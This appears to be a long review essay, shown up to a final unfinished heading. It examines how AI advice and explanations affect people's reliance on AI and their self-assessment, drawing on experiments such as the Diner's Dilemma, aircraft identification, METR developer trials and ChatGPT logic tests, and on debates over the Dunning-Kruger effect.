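In each round, three diners each order a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster and split the bill equally. They score points for good food at a low cost. Lobster always earns a diner more points in that round, but each diner scores 20 if everyone orders hot dogs and only about 13 if everyone orders lobster. The other two diners are simulated and tend to copy the player's last order, so the player has to work out how reliably they copy before choosing what to order in the long run.

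Everyone played three games of 55 to 60 rounds. The simulated diners behaved differently in each, so lobster was the better order in the first and third games and hot dogs in the second. The adviser estimated how often the other diners copied each order and recommended the dish that should earn more points. Players saw its recommendation only if they moved the mouse over the adviser.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 versions of the adviser. Half the versions explained the recommendation with a bar chart of the points the adviser expected from each dish. The adviser tracked the other diners automatically in half the versions, while in the rest the player had to enter estimates with two sliders. The researchers also added either no errors to the adviser's estimates, moderate errors of up to 25 percentage points, or large errors of up to 50.

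Players chose the better dish 59% of the time on average. The adviser would have chosen it 78% of the time without added errors and 60% of the time with large ones. The average player would therefore have done no worse by always following the adviser, even the version with large errors.

Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with the Diner's Dilemma, with a related public goods game, and with such games in general. After about 11 minutes of training, they took the 11-question test. The questions included what a hot dog costs and which dish to order if the other diners always copy you.

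| Measures compared | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| Self-rated familiarity and measured expertise | −0.304 |
| Self-rated familiarity and choosing the better dish | −0.103 |
| Measured expertise and choosing the better dish | 0.163 |
| Self-rated familiarity and stated trust in the adviser | 0.241 |
| Self-rated familiarity and following the adviser | −0.289 |

A value of zero would mean no link. The first three figures are simple correlations, while the last two come from a statistical model that also adjusts for measured expertise. A correlation of −0.304 means self-rated familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in test scores, so many people who said they knew the game probably did.

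In this game, people who claimed knowledge tended to neglect the adviser, but measured expertise had no direct link to trust or to following the advice. People who scored higher on the test kept better track of the game, and those who kept track followed the adviser slightly more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that skilled players could tell the advice was good.

Neglecting the adviser differs somewhat from overruling it. People followed it in only 33% of rounds on average, although ordering at random would have matched its recommendation about half the time. The figure is probably this low because rounds in which a player never looked at the adviser counted as not following it. People who claimed more familiarity also consulted it less. A loan officer whose software displays a prediction on every file can't avoid the advice so easily.

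### What the explanations changed

Overall, adding the bar chart made no detectable difference to how often people followed the adviser. Schaffer and colleagues then divided participants into quarters by self-rated familiarity. The least familiar quarter followed the adviser in about 40% of rounds with the explanation and 30% without it. The researchers found no effect in the other three quarters.

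This is weaker evidence of a difference between the quarters than it seems. Each comparison had 118 to 156 people, so it could have missed a modest effect in the more familiar quarters. The researchers did not report a direct test of whether the explanation's effect on following the AI changed with familiarity.

They tested awareness during the second game by hiding the screen and asking players to estimate how often they had ordered hot dogs and how often each of the other diners copied each order. Among players who claimed the most familiarity, those who saw explanations gave less accurate estimates than those who did not.

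The paper's abstract says that explanations led to "automation bias" here, which usually means over-reliance. But these people did not follow the adviser detectably more when it gave explanations. They only knew less about what was happening in the game. Schaffer and colleagues think information overload is the most likely cause. If so, the explanations distracted these people, just as explanations distracted skilled Minecraft players and slowed them down.

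People who already thought they knew the game did not follow the adviser detectably less once it explained itself, as they should have if the explanations had inflated their self-confidence. The experiment can't show directly whether explanations raise self-confidence, because participants rated their familiarity with the game before they saw any. Schaffer and colleagues use familiarity as a sign of overconfidence because it went with lower test scores, but participants never estimated how many questions or rounds they would get right.

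### From the game to the job

The experiment's expertise test covered rules of the Diner's Dilemma that most participants had learned a few minutes earlier, so it measured how well they had absorbed the training more than skill built up through practice.

Carelessness could also have produced much of the pattern. Someone who agrees with every statement on a questionnaire will claim to be familiar with the game and to trust the adviser. If they also skim the training and rush through the rounds, they will do badly on the test and rarely consult the adviser. The researchers removed 22 people with suspicious answers, such as the same rating for every question, but kept other inattentive players because real users are often inattentive.

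A loan officer who says she knows lending is relying on years of work, while few people have any such basis for saying they know the Diner's Dilemma. Self-rated familiarity may therefore match skill much better among practitioners, and it would be wrong to assume that the most confident officer in a branch is one of its worst.

### Experience with AI

People who know a lot about AI may know little about the task it advises on. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how knowledge of AI affects people's use of it by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random and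 came with no explanation of how the adviser had reached it.

The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined how much the person had heard about AI, whether they had programmed or used AI applications, and how they did on two quiz questions. The questions were so hard that only 25 people got both right.

Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much.

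The fall is less certain than the rise. The model's coefficients imply that people change their answers most often at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure also seems to be for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the same model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, but they peak at a much lower score, about 0.2.

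These percentages also don't show whether people were right to change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn looked at this for people who had done poorly in the practice rounds. When these people changed an answer on the AI's advice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

The researchers also report that self-confident people changed their answers less, but they define self-confidence as accuracy in five practice rounds. Participants learned after each round whether they had been right, so they had some idea of their ability, but the researchers didn't ask how sure they were. People who got all five practice aircraft right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. This result is about measured expertise, and we would expect it from people responding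 sensibly to evidence of their own skill.

### Officers in training

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, did the same task. The cadets were not yet officers, but they had military training and instruction in AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

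On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and background in AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still being tested. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

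Neither background in AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. This doesn't rule out the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found, because the model tested only for a steady increase or decrease. But it suggests that something else about the cadets protected them. Kahn and colleagues think it was the cadets' training, though they can't prove it. The cadets may also have taken a military task more seriously, and they did the experiment three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

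Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice, rejecting it in 44.4% of cases compared with the public's 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the totals don't fit the researchers' description of counting only cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Each cadet judged five easier aircraft, and AI advice came with about four in nine of them, which makes about 524 cases. The researchers counted 516, so they must have included nearly all the cases in which the AI agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected right advice.

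This problem does not undermine the result about wrong advice. With two possible answers, people can switch to the wrong one only if they started with the right one. The cadets were more accurate in practice (77% against 52%), so they probably had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

None of these participants had done the task for a living. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with people who had. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks on those projects between February and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

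The developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers recorded how long each task took, but no one does the same task both with and without AI, so they could only guess how long each would otherwise have taken. Years of experience with the code evidently did not make that guess accurate. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

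The developers overrated the help they got from AI, which doesn't prove that experienced practitioners overrate themselves when they use it. Someone who overrates her own unaided skill should expect little benefit from an assistant, but the developers expected a lot. The trial didn't measure how accurate they thought their own judgement was, and it didn't vary whether the AI explained its suggestions.

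The slowdown is also less certain than the misjudgement. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method designed for small samples and estimated that the effect of AI was between a 0.2% saving in time and a 41.6% increase. The original range, from 1.6% to 39.0% longer, excluded zero. But even if AI made no difference to their speed, developers who thought it had saved them a fifth of their time were wrong. METR (2025) wrote that people's poor estimates were a much more robust lesson from the trial than the slowdown.

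The slowdown finding is now out of date as well. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For new recruits, the estimated saving was 4%. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown, but they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most with those tasks.

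AI tools have continued to improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a program run faster, using one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it compares the two models but does not show how much either helped.

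It is less clear whether practitioners have become better at judging the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who had been programming for 12 years on average, from February to April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, but nobody measured their actual speed, so they may have gained more or been more enthusiastic.

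METR's own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to the staff knowing about the earlier trial and adjusting their estimates closer to the truth. The staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may have benefited less from AI. If METR is right, practitioners may learn to judge themselves more accurately by seeing how wrong their peers have been than by spending a few more years in the job.

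### Which kind of experience matters

Research on clinicians could fill some of these gaps, but much of it addresses different questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, including 53 on explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, the explanations made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats took more mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both.

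Strong and colleagues also counted 57 studies that measured trust in the AI, mostly through questionnaires, but relatively few of the 140 examined calibration. The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues recorded clinicians' confidence, but it compared clinicians with different levels of experience on their accuracy.

The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that explanations inflate the self-confidence of people with long careers more than that of beginners. The clearest warning sign so far is a person's claim to know the task. In the dining game, people who made this claim tended to neglect useful advice and, when shown explanations, to lose track of the game. But the players were members of the public, and the claim may be a much less reliable warning sign among people who have reason to say they know their job.

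The results are better for measured expertise. It was associated with better play in the dining game, and Morrison and colleagues found that skilled birdwatchers were better than novices at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. But measured expertise didn't explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, so skill at the task is probably not the only thing that helps.

The developers' estimates suggest that years in the job are a poor substitute for either measure. A bank could instead test how well its loan officers judge their own performance on old files whose outcomes it already knows.

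## Whether the pattern is a Dunning-Kruger effect

Calling a loan officer's overconfidence a Dunning-Kruger effect implies that she overrates herself because she is bad at judging loans, and that a more skilled colleague would overrate himself less or not at all. Psychologists have argued for more than 20 years about whether low skill causes people to overrate themselves. AI complicates the argument because a person's results with it depend on more than her own skill.

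### When everyone makes the same guess

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers, and each guesses that she scored at the 65th percentile, above 65% of her colleagues. The table sorts them into quarters by actual score.

| Quarter | Average actual percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

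All the officers made the same guess, so none of them has more insight than any other, even though the bottom quarter looks badly deluded, the third quarter self-aware and the top quarter modest. The guesses of the students in the 1999 study were also fairly similar on the logic test, where the bottom and top quarters placed their scores only six points apart. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) argues that the original studies showed only that most people think they are better than average.

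That tendency explains why the errors are lopsided. If everyone guessed the 50th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate by 37.5 points on average and the top quarter would underestimate by the same amount. If everyone guessed the 65th instead, the bottom quarter would overestimate by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate by 22.5.

The rest of the pattern comes from regression to the mean. When two measures don't match perfectly, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Luck is one reason. Suppose two officers would each normally get 10 files right out of 20. One draws easy files and gets 13, while the other draws hard ones and gets 7. Both guess that they got 10. The first seems to underestimate herself by three and the second to overestimate herself by three, although both judged their usual ability exactly. In the British Psychological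 Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala call the underlying fault "double dipping" because researchers use the same score to rank people and to work out how wrong they were.

Plotting each person's error (her estimate minus her score) against her score has the same fault, since the score then appears on both axes. This builds in a slope:

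Slope = r × (spread of estimates ÷ spread of scores) − 1

Here r is the correlation between estimates and scores, and spread means the standard deviation. If estimates are unrelated to scores, r is zero and the slope is −1, so overestimation falls by one point for each extra point scored. If r is 0.3 and the spreads are equal, the slope is −0.7. The slope reaches zero only if estimates rise point for point with scores. A downward slope therefore shows that people know their scores imperfectly, but not that low scorers know theirs any worse than high scorers do.

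### Whether low scorers really have less insight

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, made this case soon after the original studies (Krueger is a different psychologist from Kruger). When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average tendency in their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided. They also tested several other variables that might link low skill to poor self-assessment and found no evidence that any did.

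Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal. Dunning (2022) writes in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that he and his colleagues have since reduced or removed the noise in test scores in several studies, and that the effect remained robust. He also cites a 2017 study that avoided double dipping by asking economics students to estimate their performance in an exam but sorting them by their grades in earlier courses. The pattern shrank somewhat but remained.

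This answers the objection about luck but not the one about identical guesses. If every student had predicted the same mark, those with weak records would still have overestimated the most. The same doubt applies to Dunning's example of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before seeing themselves on video. Perhaps nearly all the students assumed they had passed, in which case those who did pass would have been right without any special insight.

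Other researchers have looked for signs of poor insight that couldn't arise from everyone making the same guess. In 2020 Gignac and Zajenkowski asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence and compared the ratings with their test scores. If less able people judge themselves less accurately, their ratings should scatter more widely around the general trend, and the trend should be a curve rather than a straight line. They found neither, and the correlation between ability and how far people's ratings fell from the trend was only −0.05.

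Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result may come from how they converted the ratings. Participants ticked one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted to IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Someone who ticked box 20 received a self-rated IQ of 135, above 99% of the population. She probably meant that she was brighter than about 80% of people, an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion inflated the apparent errors of able people and shrank the overestimates of less able ones. Hiller did not reanalyse the data and concedes that he can't be sure what participants meant, so the matter is unsettled. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, still considers the effect negligible and limited to part of the population.

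Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) provide the best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the 1999 grammar test online with 3,515 people and the logic test with 3,543, and compared two models of how a person estimates her score. In both models, she starts with a belief about her ability and adjusts it according to which answers she thinks she got right. This alone makes low scorers overestimate and high scorers underestimate, because everyone's estimate stays partly tied to the starting belief. Estimating a score this way is sensible, and it is a real psychological process rather than a statistical accident.

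The models differ in how often people misjudge whether an answer was right. In one, everybody does so equally often. In the other, the rate falls as the score rises:

Chance of misjudging an answer = starting rate − reduction × (score ÷ 20)

The best-fitting values for the logic test imply that someone with no right answers would misjudge whether an answer was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and someone with a perfect score would do so 35% of the time. For the grammar test, the rates were 45% and 35%.

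This second model fitted both sets of data better, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the model reduced the squared errors in predicting people's estimates by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic (calculated from the reported figures). The gain was small partly because individuals vary a great deal in ways that neither model accounts for, and partly because the models differ most at extreme scores, which few people had. So low scorers do seem somewhat worse at spotting their mistakes, but a pattern much like the famous one would appear even if they weren't.

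*Skill and self-knowledge* reports a result less favourable to a Dunning-Kruger effect. Poor performers' confidence did contain less information about which answers were right, much as Jansen and colleagues found. But their self-monitoring was no worse than good performers' once the researchers allowed for the difference in performance, and they were less confident than good performers. Almost all of the pattern came from differences in performance rather than in self-monitoring. In support of the effect, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, asked 383 undergraduates to judge each of their answers on a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

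These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. It is partly a matter of definition whether missing one's own mistakes is a second deficit or just how a lack of skill appears to the person who has it.

How people rate themselves also depends on what researchers ask. Hall and Smith had students rate their general knowledge of politics instead of guessing a test score. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports that the students consistently recognised how little they knew. An officer might likewise rate her knowledge of credit modestly and still overestimate how many files in a set she would get right.

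### What survives the criticism

Dunning points out that people still misjudge themselves, whatever the cause. IASE's *Statisticians React to the News* agrees that even if the whole pattern were regression to the mean, it would be worth knowing that people of low ability overestimate themselves. This is true if low scores reflect low skill, but if they mostly reflect bad luck, the overestimation should disappear on the next test. The economics students' results suggest that it isn't all luck.

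The right remedy for a bank would still depend on the cause. If all its officers expect to get about the same number of files right, showing them their past results might be enough. If the weakest officers can't recognise a bad decision, they also need to learn more about lending.

Dunning adds that the effect is strongest when people hold a systematic false theory. For example, some people confidently say that £100 will be worth £200 after 20 years at 5% compound interest, because they add £5 a year. The right answer is £265. People with no theory are more aware that they don't know. A false rule about default, learned from an AI's explanations, might cause overconfidence in the same way.

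In a 2026 interview with Nautilus, Dunning defined the effect more narrowly than many researchers do. To him, the effect is that the worst performers don't know they are the worst, together with the mechanism that connects their poor performance to their lack of awareness. He excluded skilled people's tendency to underrate themselves, which he attributed to their assuming that others know as much as they do. An experiment that finds a gap between confidence and accuracy shows neither the lack of awareness nor the mechanism unless it also measures who performs worst.

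### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pattern holds when people use AI. In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions like those on American law school admission tests. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question. Jansen and colleagues had used the same questions, so the 3,543 people in their study served as a comparison group without AI.

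People with ChatGPT got 12.98 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.50. The average score in the earlier study was 9.45. The table divides the people with ChatGPT by score, and the groups are unequal because many people tied.

| Group by score | People | Mean score | Mean estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
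| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

Unlike in the classic pattern, even the best performers overestimated themselves. But the lowest-scoring group overestimated by much more than the highest (p = 0.006). The correlation between estimates and scores was 0.32, and the slope formula gives −0.59.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate.

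| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Mean score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Mean estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Mean confidence when right | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Gap in overestimation between lowest and highest groups (effect size d) | 0.73 | 1.42 |

People overestimated their scores by about the same amount with ChatGPT as without it, which weakens the usual summary of the research, that AI makes people overconfident. They were also about equally bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, choosing the one they were more confident in would have picked the right answer about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without, compared with 50% for guessing.

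### Whether the slope disappeared

Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect. They base this on a model that tries to separate a general tendency to overestimate (bias) from a lack of information about one's own skill (noise):

Chance of getting a question right = Φ(skill)

Chance she thinks she has = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. When noise equals 1, bias shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction. Noise above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so that weak performers overestimate more and strong ones less. Fernandes and colleagues count the result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if bias is above zero and noise is above 1.

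In the first comparison, bias was 0.23 and noise was 1.78 for people without AI. With those values, someone whose skill should earn 5 out of 20 would expect about 8, while someone who should earn 15 would expect about 14. With ChatGPT, bias was 0.45 and noise was 1.01. The first person would again expect about 8, but the second would expect about 17. The main change is that strong performers go from slightly underestimating their scores to overestimating them.

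The second experiment gave a similar but less clear result. Noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The 95% interval for noise with AI ran from 0.93 to 1.36, which is consistent with either no Dunning-Kruger effect or a moderate one.

The model and the raw scores can suggest different conclusions because the model allows for luck. With ChatGPT, more than half the people in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16, so a lucky guess or two could move someone from one group to another. If all the questions were equally hard, chance would account for roughly half the variation in scores in that experiment and three-quarters in the second experiment's AI group, compared with about a third for people without AI. Much of the remaining slope could therefore be regression to the mean. Such similar scores also make any effect of skill harder to detect.

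AI probably weakened the pattern, but "disappeared" is too strong. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, writes that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts, but the group averages don't show this. Dunning told Nautilus that one research group had found AI reversing the effect, so that the best performers became more overconfident than the worst. He didn't name the group, but if he meant this research, its figures show no reversal. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people about equally skilled while leaving them just as unaware of how well they had done.

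### What the ChatGPT users were overrating

Participants estimated how many problems they had solved "using the AI", so the estimates cover the joint result. After the test, they also guessed that ChatGPT would have got about 18 right by itself, but it averaged 13.65. They thought they would have got 11.6 right alone. About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Much of their overestimation probably came from a high opinion of ChatGPT rather than of themselves.

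The 246 participants in the first experiment, and the AI group in the second, rated their knowledge of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20, but did not score any better. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence", and the article calls this a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

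That goes beyond the evidence. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation, and nobody tested what the participants knew. People who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also estimate their scores generously, as with the players who claimed to know the restaurant game. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, correlated more weakly with overestimation, and only one of the four correlations was statistically significant.

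The experiments also do not isolate the effect of explanations, because ChatGPT could give reasons for its answers and no group received the same answers without reasons. The participants were members of the public, few of whom had ever taken the law-school test.

People who use AI don't always overestimate themselves either. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a short final test. The group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and the group with only an AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between the five groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

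### Koch's alternative

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, the independent researcher Christopher Koch argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is the wrong model for AI use because it covers only skill and self-rated skill. He proposes tracking four things: the quality of a person's work, their understanding, their calibration and their rating of their own ability. Without AI, work quality and understanding usually go together, but AI can improve the work much faster than the understanding. If people then judge themselves by the work, their self-ratings rise with it while their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling".

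Suppose the loan officer gets six files in ten right alone and eight with the AI. After a year, she still gets six right alone but thinks she would get eight. Testing her with the AI would not reveal her overestimate, because she does get eight right with it.

Koch's main evidence for a gap between output and understanding is a field experiment with 994 students. Compared with the control group, students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in later tests without it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Koch predicts the same gap in other settings where an AI system does the work without making people practise their own reasoning.

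Koch's account is useful for deciding what to measure, but it only synthesizes other people's research. None of the experiments he draws on measured all four things in the same people. His evidence on self-assessment comes mainly from Fernandes and colleagues, whose second experiment found no more overestimation with AI than without it. Koch's definition is consistent with this result because it includes cases where calibration merely fails to improve, but this breadth also makes the idea harder to refute. He acknowledges that the evidence comes from few kinds of task.

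### Which label fits practitioners

"Overestimation" is a better term than "Dunning-Kruger effect" for experienced practitioners who expect to get more cases right than they do, because it describes what researchers have measured without implying a cause. On average, the estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* greatly overestimated how many prices they would get right, but this average doesn't show that the least accurate agents overestimated the most. Moore and Healy would expect most people to overestimate themselves on such a hard task, whatever their skill.

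Calling the pattern a Dunning-Kruger effect could also lead a bank to focus its checks on its weakest officers, when even the highest scorers who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done. The name is also unkind. Dunning told Nautilus that his biggest regret is that people now use it as an insult.

A bank could test for a Dunning-Kruger effect by having its officers judge two sets of old files and rate their confidence in each decision. It would rank the officers by their scores on the first set and compare their expected and actual scores on the second, so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both the ranking and the comparison. Kruger and Dunning's account would fit if the weakest officers overestimated their scores the most and were also worse at telling their good decisions from their bad ones than their lower accuracy could explain. To attribute the effect to AI explanations,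 the bank would have to show explanations to a random half of its officers and find that they increased overestimation most among the weakest.

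## Whether misjudging oneself lowers team performance

Misjudging oneself lowers team performance only when it leads a person to overrule an AI that would have done better, or to follow one that does worse. If a loan officer expects to judge 90% of applicants correctly and judges 80% correctly, but handles every file as a well-calibrated colleague would, her overconfidence does the bank no harm.

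### What the mistake costs

Suppose she sorts applicants into four risk grades and can either grade a file herself or hand it to an AI. Half the files are easy, and she gets 80% of those right. The other half are hard, and she gets 45% of those right. The AI gets 70% right on both kinds. She knows this, and hands over a file whenever she thinks the AI is more likely than she is to get it right.

If the officer judges herself accurately, she keeps the easy files and hands the hard ones to the AI. Together, she and the AI get 75% right, more than the AI alone (70%) or the officer alone (62.5%).

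Now suppose she is 30 points overconfident on the hard files and expects to get 75% of them right. She grades every file herself and gets 62.5% right, so the bank would do better to let the AI grade everything. If she is instead 15 points underconfident on all files, she expects to get 65% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. She leaves every file to the AI, which gets 70% right.

A simple formula gives the loss:

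Loss = share of files that go to the wrong grader × difference in accuracy on those files

Overconfidence lowers the team's accuracy by ½ × 25 = 12.5 points, and underconfidence lowers it by ½ × 10 = 5. Overconfidence does more harm here only because the AI's advantage on hard files is bigger than the officer's advantage on easy ones. The table shows the team's accuracy with better and worse AIs.

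| AI's accuracy | Accurate self-judgement | 30 points overconfident on hard files | 15 points underconfident on all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 70% | 75% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 62.5% | 65% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 60% |

When the AI is right 85% of the time, neither overconfidence nor underconfidence changes what the grader does. When it is right only 40% of the time, she should grade every file herself. Overconfidence then does no harm, but underconfidence leads her to give the AI hard files that she would have graded slightly better.

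The size of her mistake matters less than whether it changes her choice. With the original AI, being 20 points overconfident on hard files would not lower the team's performance, because she would expect to get 65% right and would still hand those files to the AI. She could also be right about herself on average and still choose badly. If she expected to get 62.5% right on both kinds of file, her average confidence would match her average accuracy, but she would hand over everything and lose the five points that her skill on easy files could have added.

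The estate agents and finance workers in *Knowing (Not) to Know* faced this kind of choice, and their combined results with the AI improved when explanations lowered their self-confidence. The model doesn't account for the practitioner misjudging the AI. If she thought it was right only 40% of the time, she would keep every file even if she judged herself perfectly. The model also covers only delegation, where she can't see the AI's answer before choosing.

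### People who overestimated their scores

Gaole He and colleagues tested whether people who overrate themselves reject good advice. They recruited 249 people online and gave them logic questions like those in law and business school admission tests. Participants read a short passage, chose one of four answers, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They did this for two sets of six questions, with four more questions in between. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right.

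The researchers varied two things at random. About half the participants saw explanations, which highlighted the five phrases that carried the most weight in the AI model. About half received a tutorial during the four middle questions.

Participants got 57% of the answers right on average across the two sets, so most would have scored higher by following the AI every time. The table compares participants by how they estimated their scores on the first set.

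| First six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads people to rely too little on the AI, which lowers accuracy. The 101 people who overestimated their scores did switch to the AI's answer much less often than the others.

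The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in the first set or on reliance on the AI, including among people who overestimated themselves. They also did not detectably add to the tutorial's effect on self-assessment. But only 28% of the people who saw the highlights gave them a clearly positive rating, so the study tested explanations that most readers found little use for.

### How the grouping creates part of the gap

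The statistical objection to the Dunning-Kruger effect applies here too, because the researchers used the same six answers to measure accuracy and to sort people into groups. Even if everyone had guessed that they got four out of six right, the people labelled as overestimators would have had the worst scores.

The sorting could also produce the difference in reliance. Two people might each get three questions right at first and miss two that the AI gets right. One accepts the AI's answers to those two and finishes with five, while the other refuses them and finishes with three. If each guesses four, the first has underestimated her score and the second has overestimated his. In this case, refusing good advice caused the overestimate rather than resulting from it.

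The last row of the table suggests that something like this happened. When the AI was wrong, the overestimators kept their right answers only 27% of the time, though people who trust their own judgement too much should be especially good at keeping them. Overconfidence doesn't easily explain that, but sorting people by score does, since both giving up right answers and refusing right advice lower a score.

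A similar problem affects another of the experiment's results. Among people who overestimated their first score and then took the tutorial, those whose overestimation fell the most also improved the most in accuracy. The correlation was −0.77, and the researchers squared it to conclude that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement. But overestimation is the estimate minus the score, which means that:

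Change in overestimation = change in estimate − change in score

The reported correlation is close to −0.7, which is about what would be expected if estimates had changed at random, by about as much as scores did. If nobody had changed their estimate, the correlation would have been exactly −1.

Overconfidence may still have caused some of the harm. A fairer test would sort people by their estimates of their own performance on one set of questions and compare how much they rely on advice on another set, or record their confidence before they see any advice.

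### Confidence recorded before the advice

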